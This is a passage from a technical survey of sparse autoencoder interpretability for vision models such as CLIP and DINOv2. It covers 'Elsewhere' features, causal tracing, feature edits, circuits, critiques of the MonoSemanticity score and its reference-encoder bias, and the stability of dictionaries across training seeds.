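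Stevens and colleagues attribute the difference between CLIP and DINOv2 to CLIP's training on captions. This is plausible because captions can use the same word for things that look nothing alike. But the comparison covers only a few concepts and one dictionary per network, and the two networks were also trained on different images. An SAE may also fail to find a feature that the network has.

### A catalogue of DINOv2 features

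Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained one dictionary on every type of token. Their version of DINOv2 turns an image into 261 vectors of 768 numbers: 256 patch tokens, the CLS token and four registers. The dictionary has 32,000 features (an expansion factor of about 42), with eight active per token on average. Its reconstructions have an $R^2$ above 0.88. Each feature's direction must be a weighted average of real activations, which is meant to make repeated training runs agree more closely.

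Users add a linear readout to DINOv2 for each task, so a feature's importance can be calculated as in the police van example, as its average contribution to the output, $\mathbb{E}[z_i]\,(d_i\cdot w)$. Classification used a wide range of features, while segmentation and depth estimation each used a narrower set with similar directions. Some of this difference may reflect the number of outputs, because a readout for a thousand classes benefits from more varied features.

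Segmentation means labelling each part of an image with what it shows. The 50 most important features for this task all fire along the edges of things, such as an animal's ears, the side of a tower or the spines of a sea urchin.

Fel, Wang and colleagues altered images in five ways and recorded how the 100 features most relevant to depth changed. They blurred the whole image, applied a local median filter that suppresses shadows, kept only fine detail, softened the image while keeping its outlines, and warped its geometry. The features fell into three groups. Some reacted to warping and to the fine-detail filter, which suggests that they track perspective lines. Others reacted mainly to the median filter and seem to depend on shadows and gradients of light. The last group reacted to blurring and to the median filter, and responds to abrupt changes in texture, such as the transition from a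 sharp foreground to a blurred background. All three are distance cues known to painters and vision scientists. The groups overlap, since many features had mixed reactions and the median filter affects two of the groups.

The dictionary also shows how information is divided among token types. In activations averaged over 1.4 million images, most features fire at any position, but some are confined to one side of the image. Three of these are active throughout the dataset and mark the left, right and bottom. Hundreds of features fire only on register tokens and respond to properties of the whole image, including motion blur, lighting, lens distortion and artistic style.

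Only one feature fires exclusively on the CLS token. It fires on every image and seems to do little more than mark the token as CLS. This is compatible with Olson and colleagues' finding of whale and warship features in CLS tokens, because a whale feature in a joint dictionary can fire on both the CLS token and the patches that show the whale, and so not count as exclusive. The CLS token also supplies only one in 261 training vectors, so representing it in detail would do little to lower a joint SAE's training loss.

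### "Elsewhere" features

The most important features for classification include some that respond to objects and object parts, as one would expect. But for classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features fires over much of the image except on the animal. Fel, Wang and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features.

Such a feature stops firing in the grass around a rabbit if the rabbit is removed from the picture. Someone who looked only at the patches where the feature is strongest would see grass, snow or carpet, and would probably label it "background". They might then conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass around them, and try to correct a bias it does not have.

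The evidence comes from a masking method called RISE. It hides random parts of an image $x$, runs the network and the SAE on what is left, and records the feature's strength $z$. The score of region $i$ is the average strength over all the masks $m$ that leave the region visible:

$$\Gamma_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\,z(x\odot m)\mid m_i=1\,\big].$$

Suppose that half the masks hide the rabbit, independently of the rest of the picture. Suppose also that a feature has strength 1 in the background when the rabbit is visible and 0 when it is hidden. The rabbit's region then scores 1, while a patch of grass scores ½ because the rabbit is visible in only half of the masks that leave that patch in view. The map peaks on the rabbit, although the feature never fires there. With a true grass feature, the map would peak on the grass instead. Using 8,000 masked copies per explanation, Fel, Wang and colleagues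 consistently found that the object mattered most.

Through attention, a token that began as a patch of grass can, after several layers, also carry the information that a rabbit is nearby. This may help the classifier, because the readout in this study uses the average of the patch tokens along with the CLS token, so evidence for "rabbit" counts in any patch token. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence across tokens helps when the object is partly hidden, but they did not test this.

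They also interpret the features as meaning "the object exists, but this token is not it". The masking test supports the first half of that interpretation better than the second. The features may be inactive on the object partly because the SAE allows only about eight active features per token. On the rabbit's tokens, features for fur and ears may take up those places.

### Tracing a feature to its cause

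Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, address the same concern with a general procedure called Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). It starts at the token where a feature fires and works backwards through the SAE's encoder and then the network. At each step, it divides the feature's strength among the inputs that contributed to it, including those that arrived through attention. The result is a map of the image patches responsible, called the feature's *effective receptive field*.

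One of their examples is a CLIP feature they named "Despair". In the image they show, it fires most strongly on a patch of bare floor, but the map highlights spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature fires only when the pills appear with a frowning face. A "roaring face" feature fires only when there are eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

To check the maps, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and put back the original patches one at a time, starting with those ranked most important. If the ranking is right, the feature's activation should recover quickly. It recovered faster with their maps than when they ranked patches by how strongly the feature fired there. This held across layers, and even ordinary local features showed a modest gain. Three other ways of calculating the maps, including plain gradients, did worse. CLIP saw few half-blank images in training,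 so its activations on them may be unusual, which is a weakness of the test.

They also estimated how common the problem is by inspecting the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Before layer 9, the only features with misleading locations were a few that fired only on the CLS token. The share of misleading features then rose to a peak of about 14% at layer 22, where they represented abstract things like "knight in armour" or "three". With 100 features per layer, the 14% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and the judgements are subjective. If the figure is roughly right, top-activating patches are a fair guide to most features, but a poor guide to a minority that may include the most abstract ones.

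### Testing an interpretation by editing

CaFE and RISE show what in an image makes a feature fire, but not whether the feature affects the network's output. Stevens and colleagues tested this by changing features directly. They used SAEs with 24,576 features, trained on 100 million patch activations from layer 11 of CLIP, and did the same for DINOv2. A user selects part of an image, and the SAE returns the features that are strongest there, with other images that activate them. The user guesses from these images what a feature stands for, then lowers the feature's strength, with the reconstruction error added back, and sees how the output changes.

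For the first task, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's output to recognise 200 species of bird, with an accuracy of 79.9%. In a photograph of a blue jay, the selected wing led to a feature for blue feathers. When they suppressed it, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Three other edits had equally sensible results:

| Bird in the photograph | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
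|---|---|---|
| Tropical kingbird | yellow feathers | Gray kingbird, which has a gray chest |
| Canada warbler | black "necklace" | Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace |
| Purple finch | red feathers | Field sparrow, which has similar wings but no red |

The second task was segmentation with DINOv2. A linear readout reached a mean IoU of 35.1%, which was enough for a test but well below the best systems. Stevens and colleagues suppressed a feature in every patch of the image, including unrelated patches. Without the "sand" feature, the readout labelled the beach "earth, ground" and "water" and left the rest of the scene almost unchanged. Suppressing a "car" feature removed the cars and a van from the segmentation, so the feature covered slightly more than cars.

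These edits test an interpretation in a way that example images cannot, because a wrong interpretation would usually predict the wrong change. But they are individual cases that people found with an interactive tool. The 79.9% and 35.1% figures measure the readouts, not how often an edit has the expected effect. The researchers also chose the sparsity penalty by looking at the resulting features.

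A later paper, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), reports less encouraging results for an SAE trained on an aircraft classifier that uses ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional architecture. Hiding the image regions where a feature fired often affected the prediction, but suppressing the feature had a much smaller effect and never changed the final label. Hiding a region is a larger intervention because it removes every feature there, along with anything the SAE missed. Suppressing one feature may also have little effect if the network represents the same evidence in several features and at several positions. The study concerns a different architecture, so it does not refute the bird results, but it suggests that they may not be typical.

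### How features build on one another

Kim, Kim and colleagues offer broader measurements, from a method that follows features from layer to layer. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which the next layer reads. They decomposed this stream at every layer and estimated how strongly each feature $u$ affects the class score $m$ through a feature $d$ in the following layer:

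$$I(u\to d)=\nabla_d m\cdot\nabla_u d\cdot(u-u_0),$$

where $u_0$ is the median strength of $u$. If a graffiti feature is 3 above its median, raises a "freight car" feature by 0.5 per unit, and that feature raises the class score by 2 per unit, the link has an importance of 3. Starting from the most important features in the last layer, the method picks those that feed them most strongly and repeats this down to the first layer. The result is a *circuit*, a small network of features that accounts for one decision.

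In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the features in layers 0 to 5 respond mainly to green. Features for round shapes appear at layer 6 and for round fruit by layer 8. At layer 9, a feature that fires only for Granny Smiths combines colour and shape, and it dominates the final decision. The curve features also form in stages, with colour contrasts combining into lines and lines into curves, as earlier researchers had found in InceptionV1.

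To test whether these circuits explain the decisions, the study measured *faithfulness*, the share of the class score that remains when the network keeps only the circuit:

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full})-m(\text{empty})} .$$

Averaged over circuits of different sizes on 1,500 images, faithfulness was 94.1% for the label-trained network, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. Circuits made of single units scored 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4% for the same networks, and random sets of features scored about 30%. These results are good, but the circuits can include the SAEs' reconstruction errors, which nobody can interpret. The method also averages each feature over all tokens and does not model attention explicitly, so it could not show how information about a rabbit reaches the grass tokens.

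Kim, Kim and colleagues then used the circuits to correct mistakes. ImageNet's freight cars are often covered in graffiti, and the circuit for one such image included a graffiti feature alongside features for containers and wheels. They removed one misleading feature for each of seven classes with known problems of this kind. The network became better at telling real examples from images with only the misleading cue. Its area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, compared with 0.917 for an existing method that analyses a class's entire training set. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848. Removing a single feature can therefore have a measurable effect, at least when a circuit has already identified that feature as important.

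### What changes when a model is adapted

People often adapt a general model such as CLIP to a narrower task. Researchers can use a dictionary to investigate whether the adapted model detects new things or makes different use of what it already detected. Lim and colleagues studied MaPLe, an adaptation method that keeps CLIP's weights fixed and trains a few extra tokens that it adds to the image and the text. The activations keep their format, so PatchSAE works on both the original and the adapted model.

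PatchSAE's features matter for classification. CLIP labelled 68.25% of ImageNet images correctly, and 64.82% when PatchSAE's reconstruction replaced the activations at layer 11. With every feature switched off, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for a thousand classes. Switching off the features that fire most often for each class greatly reduced accuracy, while switching off the same number at random had little effect until the number was large.

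They then compared each class's most active features before and after adaptation on 11 datasets. On one dataset of flower photographs, accuracy for the classes used in training rose from 56.3% to 88.1%, yet on average 10.8 of each class's top features were the same in both versions and only 0.01 were new. The adapted model had learned to connect existing features with the right flowers. Accuracy on flowers left out of training stayed about the same (69.3% before, 68.4% after), which fits this explanation, since new connections for some classes wouldn't necessarily help with others.

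Satellite images were the main exception. On average, 4.1 features per class became highly active and 6.9 stayed highly active, while accuracy rose from 42.6% to 73.1%. A texture dataset showed the same pattern more weakly, with 1.7 new features per class. These features may have been less useful to CLIP in ordinary photographs.

The method is biased towards finding reuse. PatchSAE learned its features from CLIP before adaptation, so if adaptation created an entirely new concept, it would be missing from the dictionary and end up in the reconstruction error. Lim and colleagues checked that the dictionary transfers by repeating the switching-off test with CLIP and MaPLe in different roles. But MaPLe keeps the original weights frozen, which also makes reuse more likely. They left full fine-tuning, where every weight can change, to future work.

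## Monosemanticity: what it means and how it is measured

Researchers call a feature monosemantic if it responds to a single concept, but they test this in three ways. Some check whether the images that activate the feature most strongly look alike. Others check whether one short description predicts where the feature fires. The most demanding test, a causal one, is whether changing the feature changes the network's output as the description predicts and in no other way.

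A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. CLIP's Brazil feature responds to a flag, a city and a pavement pattern, which look nothing alike but are all easy to label "Brazil". The top images of an "Elsewhere" feature may all contain rabbits, but neither "rabbit" nor "grass" describes where it fires. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, by Pach, Karthik and colleagues, describes a golden retriever feature that, when strengthened in LLaVA's image encoder, could make the model write about dogs of any kind.

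### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach and colleagues also introduced a measure that several later studies have adopted, the *MonoSemanticity score* (MS). It tests whether a feature's images are alike. It needs a large set of images that the SAE did not see in training, and a *reference encoder*, usually DINOv2, that turns each image into a vector. The similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The feature's strengths are rescaled to run from 0 on the image where it is weakest to 1 where it is strongest. With $\tilde a_n$ as the rescaled strength on image $n$, the score is

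$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}.$$

This is a weighted average of the similarities, in which a pair counts only if the feature fires on both images. Suppose a feature fires on just three images in the set: parrot A at strength 1, parrot B at 0.8 and a ruler at 0.5.

| Pair | Similarity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| parrot A, parrot B | 0.9 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.72 |
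| parrot A, ruler | 0.1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.05 |
| parrot B, ruler | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 1.7 | 0.81 |

The score is 0.81/1.7 = 0.48. If the feature fired on the ruler at only 0.1, the score would be 0.75, because weak responses to unrelated images get little weight.

The preprint describes the score as a weighted average, but its formula divides by the number of pairs. For the three images alone, that formula gives 0.81/3 = 0.27. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet it would give less than a billionth, since almost every pair has a weight of zero. A feature could approach 1 only if it fired at full strength on nearly every image and the images were all alike, so this formula cannot have produced the preprint's reported scores of 1.00. The published version gives the formula for the weighted average, which can reach 1 even if the feature fires on only a few images.

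### Results on CLIP

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's CLS token at five depths, with $K=20$. With DINOv2 as the reference encoder, the best single unit scored 0.01 at every depth, while the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the depth and the SAE. But the best feature says little about the rest of a dictionary, and the averages in the preprint's appendix are much lower, between 0.03 and 0.23. These are the results for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's final output:

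| Expansion factor | Features | Best MS | Average MS | Worst MS | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no SAE | 768 units | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| 1 | 768 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 66.8% |
| 4 | 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.23 | −0.03 | 74.1% |
| 16 | 12,288 | 0.91 | 0.19 | −0.07 | 77.6% |
| 64 | 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.12 | 78.2% |

Even when an SAE had no more features than the layer has units, about 90% of its features scored better than the units, so sparsity helps without extra width. Wider dictionaries contain more high-scoring features, but their average score falls beyond an expansion factor of 4.

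The sparsity level has a larger effect. With one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37, but the SAE explained only 31.3% of the variance. With 50 active features, it explained 74.9%, and the average score fell to 0.07. The appendix lists an expansion factor of 16 for these SAEs, although the row for $K=20$ matches the results for a factor of 1 in the table above.

The perfect scores at the largest width may come from features that fire on very few images. If a feature fires on only two images in the evaluation set, and they are near-identical photographs, it scores about 1 however strongly it responds to each, even if it fires on unrelated things outside that set. The widest SAEs have between 49,152 and 65,536 features, about as many as there are validation images or more, so some features probably fire on very few of them. Requiring a minimum number of activating images would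 guard against this.

The low scores of CLIP's own units are also partly a product of the method. A unit takes positive and negative values and is rarely zero, so after rescaling, a typical image has a strength near the middle of the range and almost every pair of images counts towards the score. The score is then close to the average similarity of all images in the set. This would explain why the units' scores barely differ, averaging 0.0135 with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. A unit whose sixteen strongest images were all parrots could still score 0.01. Comparing the scores of units and features therefore exaggerates the improvement, although the blind ratings that Kim, Kim and colleagues collected also favoured features at every layer.

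### Agreement with human judgement

Pach and colleagues tested the score against people's judgement in 1,000 questions. Each question showed two grids of images, the sixteen that most activated one feature or unit and the sixteen that most activated another. For each question, three people from a pool of 71 paid workers chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing", and the majority decided.

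People chose the grid with the higher MS in 82.8% of cases, averaged evenly over score differences from 0 to 0.9. The preprint reported 79.0%. Agreement with MS rose from 56.6% for differences below 0.1, where guessing would give 50%, to 100% for differences above 0.8.

This is good evidence that large differences in MS match how alike people find the images. It doesn't show that people could name the concept or predict which other images would activate the feature, and the grids did not include weaker activations. Many reported improvements are also smaller than 0.1. Averaging over thousands of features can reliably detect a change that small, but a person comparing two individual features would often miss it.

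The score also favours narrow concepts. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things. The first three features, which have to be the most broadly useful, had an average score of 0.06, compared with 0.24 for the last and largest group. A feature for birds may stand for one concept and still score lower than a feature for parrots, because birds look less alike than parrots do. A low score can therefore mean either that a feature is broad or that it mixes unrelated concepts.

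### How the reference encoder changes the score

Some encoders give almost any two images a high similarity, and this raises every score. A little algebra shows why. If $e_n$ is the reference encoder's vector for image $n$, scaled to length 1, then $s_{nm}=e_n\cdot e_m$, and the numerator of MS equals

$$\tfrac12\Big(\big\|\textstyle\sum_n\tilde a_n e_n\big\|^2-\sum_n\tilde a_n^2\Big).$$

For a feature that fires on many images, the last term hardly matters, and MS is approximately the squared length of the feature's weighted average image vector. Vectors that point in different directions largely cancel out in that average. But if all of an encoder's vectors point partly in the same direction, the shared part does not cancel, and even a random set of images gets a high score.

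Filus and Pokuciński (2026) measured the strength of this bias in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. The average cosine similarity between two images' vectors was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another image-text model) and 0.07 for DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2). They trained SAEs on all three networks and scored each SAE with each network as the reference encoder. Scores were always highest with CLIP as the reference and lowest with DINOv3.

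The appendix of Pach and colleagues' preprint shows the same effect. On CLIP's final output, the average score of the original units rises from 0.01 to 0.48 when a smaller CLIP model replaces DINOv2 as the reference encoder. For the Matryoshka SAE with an expansion factor of 4, the average rises from 0.23 to 0.62. A simple correction, $(\mathrm{MS}-b)/(1-b)$, rescales the scores so that the original units' average $b$ becomes zero. The SAE's corrected average is 0.22 with DINOv2 and 0.27 with CLIP, so most of the difference disappears. Both encoders also predicted people's choices about equally well. The reference encoder thus affects the level of the scores much more than which features rank highest, so uncorrected scores from different encoders are not comparable.

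Filus and Pokuciński proposed a measure that needs no reference encoder, the *Tversky Monosemanticity Score*, named after Amos Tversky's psychological theory of similarity. It describes each image $n$ by the set $B_n$ of features whose strength exceeds their average in training. For each feature, it takes up to 1,000 pairs of images that activate it and averages

$$\frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cup B_m|}.$$

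If one image activates features for parrots, feathers and branches, and another activates features for parrots, feathers and sky, they share two of four features, so the pair scores 0.5. Across 54 SAEs, the feature-by-feature correlation between this score and MS ranged from 0.22 to 0.93. It was mostly above 0.75 for DINOv3 and varied most for CLIP.

This measure avoids the encoder's bias but depends on the other features in the dictionary. A feature for red that fires on cars, tulips and flags would score low, even though it stands for one concept, because the other active features differ each time. Duplicate features would raise each other's scores. The measure works best when a concept tends to appear with the same other concepts, as wings do with beaks and feathers.

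### Can anyone name the concept?

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether a description predicts where a feature fires. They adapted a method from language models:

1. Split each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA write a caption for each square.
2. Give a language model the captions from five strongly activating images, along with the feature's strength in each square, and ask what the feature responds to.
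3. Give a language model this explanation and the captions from ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the strengths.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual strengths.

A correlation of 1 would mean the explanation predicts the feature perfectly. Across 27 combinations of SAE, network and image collection, the average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Captions lose visual detail and the language model makes mistakes, so a low correlation does not prove a feature has no clear meaning. Chiaburu and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 16 people did the same task for two features, "branches" and "water". People's accuracy in predicting the strengths in an image had a correlation of 0.62 with the language model's accuracy. With only 14 usable images, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

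They concluded that MS does not correlate with this naming score. But they calculated MS with the preprint's misprinted formula, which gives a feature a higher score for firing strongly on many images. For every network and image collection, their highest MS came from SAEs with about half of all features active, and the lowest from SAEs with 0.8% active. Their scores ranged from 0.0004 to 0.106, well below those of Pach and colleagues, and the formula probably explains much of the gap. It is still unclear whether correctly calculated MS predicts how easily people can name a feature.

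Another approach is to compare features with existing labels, as Bau and colleagues did for single units. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite images in 64 numbers for each 10-metre square of land. They checked how many of 20 groups of mapped concepts, such as water or cropland, each SAE feature could help detect. They found that 88% of features could help detect at most one group, whereas the median for the original 64 dimensions was 12. But most features matched no group. These features may represent something the maps leave out, or nothing a person would recognise. SAEs with fixed random directions gave similar results, so a low count is weak evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts.

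### Does the feature have one causal role?

Filus and Pokuciński also tested the effect of removing features. For each SAE, they trained a linear classifier to recognise 100 object classes from the SAE's features. They set the features with the largest weights for one class to zero and recorded how far accuracy on that class fell. Accuracy tended to fall further for SAEs with higher average monosemanticity scores. When they removed one feature, the correlation between MS and the fall in accuracy, across 18 SAEs per network, was 0.88 for DINOv3, 0.82 for BLIP2 and 0.72 for CLIP. The Tversky score had a slightly higher correlation than MS for CLIP (0.78) and a slightly lower one for the other two. When they removed 16 or more features from the CLIP SAEs, neither score had a statistically significant correlation with the fall.

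The 18 SAEs differed in sparsity level, which may account for much of this result. A small $K$ tends to raise monosemanticity scores, and it also concentrates the evidence for a class in fewer features, so removing one lowers accuracy more. The test also measures the drop in accuracy only on the target class. If the model used one feature to recognize both parrots and rulers, removing it could greatly reduce accuracy on parrots, and this would count as a success. A test for a single causal role would also have to show that accuracy on other classes is unaffected.

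Stevens and colleagues come closer to such a test with their bird edits, because they compared the new prediction with what the feature's description implied. Pach and colleagues caution that a high MS does not guarantee a precise effect, and that some features detect a concept well but have no clear effect on the output.

### Training for higher scores

In a TopK SAE, the reconstruction depends only on the $K$ strongest features for each activation, so many others can respond almost as strongly. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, added a penalty on these other responses. For each image, the penalty is the sum of the strengths that TopK discards, counting only features that some other image in the batch uses. This encourages each feature to respond either strongly or hardly at all. They also tried penalising the ratio $\|a\|_1/\|a\|_2$, where $a$ holds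 all the strengths before selection. If $m$ features are active at equal strength, this ratio is $\sqrt m$, so reducing it concentrates the activity in fewer features.

The penalty on runners-up raised the average MS by 0.008 to 0.13 in all 18 combinations of network, image collection and sparsity level, with almost no change in $R^2$. The ratio penalty usually helped less. These gains partly reflect tuning, because Jacquier and colleagues chose each penalty's strength to maximize MS on separate validation images without worsening reconstruction.

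Their second measure, *class purity*, is a more independent check. It is the share of a feature's activating images that belong to its most common ImageNet class. At $K=32$, the penalty on runners-up raised the average from 0.22 to 0.28 for CLIP and from 0.24 to 0.38 for a vision transformer trained on labelled images. Most of the images that activate a typical feature therefore still come from outside its most common class. Such a feature can still be monosemantic. ImageNet has over a hundred classes of dog, so a feature for dogs in general would have very low purity.

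*MonoLoss* (2026) uses MS as a training objective. A high MS is then no longer independent evidence of monosemanticity, because the SAE may have learned whatever the reference encoder represents as similar. Such SAEs need testing with a different encoder, and preferably with people too.

### When can an SAE recover single concepts?

Mathematics gives a partial answer. Suppose a layer really does represent concepts as directions of length 1, and let the *coherence* $\mu$ be the largest inner product between any two of them, ignoring its sign. A standard result in sparse coding concerns an activation that is an exact sum of $K$ of these directions. If

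$$K<\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big),$$

then no other combination of the directions is as sparse, and well-known algorithms will find the right one. In the earlier example with parrot, snow and car, the coherence is ½, so the limit is 1.5 and the guarantee covers only one concept at a time.

The guarantee is also limited at realistic sizes. However they are arranged, 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.035, so the guarantee holds for at most 14 active concepts. Pach and colleagues used an SAE of this size with an average of 20 active features. The SAE may still succeed, because the guarantee covers the worst possible combinations and most combinations are easier. But an SAE's encoder makes only a single pass and is generally less accurate than the algorithms in the theorem.

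The result also assumes that the directions are known. To learn them, an SAE needs training data in which the concepts appear in varied combinations. Chiaburu and colleagues add that sparsity and nearly perpendicular directions do not guarantee that people will recognise the concepts.

They also measured the coherence of their own SAEs. The L1 SAEs had the same coherence, 0.2111, for two different networks and all three image collections. The same number of random directions of the same dimension would have about this coherence, which suggests that training hardly changed these dictionaries. This casts doubt on part of their comparison.

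### Comparing types of model

No study has measured monosemanticity in classifiers, CLIP, DINO and diffusion models on the same scale, so the table collects the closest comparisons. Numbers can be compared only within a row, except in the first row, where they can't be compared at all. The results from Jacquier and colleagues are for ordinary TopK SAEs on ImageNet with $K=32$. The naming scores are for an SAE that selects features one at a time, subtracting each from the activation before choosing the next.

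| Measure | Label-trained transformer | Image-text models | DINO models | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average MS, each network as its own reference encoder (Jacquier and colleagues) | 0.35 | CLIP 0.50, SigLIP2 0.59 | – | – |
| Class purity, weighted by strength (Jacquier and colleagues) | 0.42 | CLIP 0.29, SigLIP2 0.36 | – | – |
| Naming score on 100 ImageNet classes (Chiaburu and colleagues) | 0.42 | SigLIP 0.32 | DINOv2 0.43 | – |
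| Configurations out of 18 with the highest Tversky score (Filus and Pokuciński) | – | CLIP 13, BLIP2 5 | DINOv3 0 | – |
| Features selected per object (Cywiński and Deja) | – | – | – | 1.9 |

The first two rows give nearly opposite rankings of the same SAEs, with the label-trained network last by MS and first by weighted purity. Neither ranking is a fair comparison, because MS is affected by how strongly each network's vectors lean in a common direction, which probably differs between networks, and purity favours a network trained to separate the same classes that the measure counts.

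The naming score uses the same procedure for all three networks, but it depends more on the type of SAE than on the network. With a TopK SAE that keeps 20% of its features active, their scores fall to between 0.05 and 0.08. For older convolutional classifiers such as InceptionV1, the evidence that SAE features are more monosemantic than units is mainly individual examples.

SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja's method for removing concepts from the images a diffusion model generates, selects the features most specific to each concept. On average, it selected 1.9 features per object. The method therefore needed few features to represent an object, but this doesn't show that each feature responds only to that object, as monosemanticity requires. The monosemanticity score (MS) could in principle test this, but a researcher would first have to decide how to combine the thousands of activations behind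 each generated image into a single strength, and whether to score each timestep separately.

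## Whether retraining finds the same features

A feature can have a clear name and similar top images but appear in only one training run. An SAE starts from random weights, and its loss has many local minima, so a different random start, or *seed*, can lead to a different dictionary for the same activations. Anyone who says that a network "has" a feature assumes that retraining the SAE would find it again.

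### Matching two dictionaries

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 of one run has no particular relation to feature 12 of another. Before comparing two dictionaries, a researcher has to pair up their features. *Stability* is the mean cosine between paired features under the best one-to-one pairing:

$$\text{Stability}(D,D')=\max_{\pi}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)}\big),$$

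where $\pi$ ranges over all ways to pair the $n$ features of $D$ with those of $D'$. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. Suppose the first run has features for parrot and snow, the second has features A and B, and the cosines are as follows:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| parrot | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| snow | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Pairing the two closest features first matches parrot with A, which leaves snow with B and gives a mean of 0.5. The best pairing matches parrot with B and snow with A, for a stability of 0.8. Some studies instead use each feature's nearest neighbour, which gives 0.85 here because A is nearest to both parrot and snow. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that the choice between best pairing and nearest neighbour hardly matters on language models, because the best pairing matches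 most features with their nearest neighbours anyway.

Identical dictionaries score 1, and unrelated ones score a little above 0 because the algorithm picks the best of many chance resemblances. For 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the score would be about 0.1.

### Does a score of 0.5 mean that half the concepts vanish?

Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 with four seeds and measured a stability of 0.542. They interpreted a score near 0.5 as meaning, to a first approximation, that half the concepts survive retraining and new, perpendicular ones replace the rest. *Archetypal SAEs* (2025), their summary for a wider audience, gives the example of an SAE trained on Monday and retrained on Tuesday, with almost half its concepts replaced.

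The score alone doesn't support this reading. Take a dictionary with two features, parrot (1, 0, 0, 0) and snow (0, 1, 0, 0), and two possible results of retraining:

- The new features are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Parrot is unchanged and snow is gone.
- The new features are (0.5, 0, 0.87, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0, 0.87). Each has turned by 60 degrees, so neither has survived intact and neither has vanished.

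Both have a stability of 0.5. To tell them apart, a researcher needs the cosine of each pair.

Real dictionaries can resemble either case. In language models, Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines have two peaks, one for features that match closely and one for "orphans" with no good counterpart. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other run, with cosines of at least 0.7. By this standard, two runs shared 42% of features for the small model Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B. This is roughly the pattern Fel and colleagues described.

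*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) gives a clear example of the other pattern in language models. It compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The mean cosine was 0.454, but only 2.2% of features counted as shared. Most features had moved partway, since about 45% would have counted as shared if that many had survived intact and the rest had vanished.

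For images, *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 4,000 of the 12,288 features in an L1 SAE on CLIP recurred across seeds with a cosine above 0.7. Fel and colleagues did not publish the distribution of cosines behind their 0.542, so readers cannot tell from that figure how many DINOv2 concepts did not recur.

### Archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues suggest a reason for the instability. Each training update to an ordinary dictionary has one part that pulls features towards the activations and another that depends on where the features already are, and so on the random start. Their remedy, the *archetypal SAE*, restricts where features can go:

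1. Group the activations with k-means. Fel and colleagues reduced DINOv2's activations for all of ImageNet to 32,000 centroids, $c_1, c_2, \dots$, which stay fixed from then on.
2. Make each feature a *convex combination* of centroids, meaning a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1.
3. Train these weights along with the encoder. After each update, set negative weights to zero and divide each feature's weights by their sum.
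4. In the *relaxed* version, also let each feature learn a small shift away from its weighted average, of length at most $\delta$.

The relaxed version's features are therefore

$$d_i=\sum_j W_{ij}\,c_j+\lambda_i,\qquad W_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j W_{ij}=1,\quad \|\lambda_i\|_2\le\delta .$$

With centroids at (2, 0) and (0, 2) and weights of ¾ and ¼, the weighted average is (1.5, 0.5). If $\delta$ is 0.1, the feature can lie anywhere within 0.1 of that point. The shift helps because centroids are averages, so weighted averages of them cannot reach the most extreme activations. The 32,000-feature DINOv2 dictionary described earlier uses this kind of construction.

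Fel and colleagues compared several methods on DINOv2, each with 2,000 features. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are the two NMF variants that accept negative activations.

| Method | $R^2$ | Stability | Coherence | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE | 83.94% | 0.710 | 0.838 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 89.52% | 0.542 | 0.728 | 141.6 |
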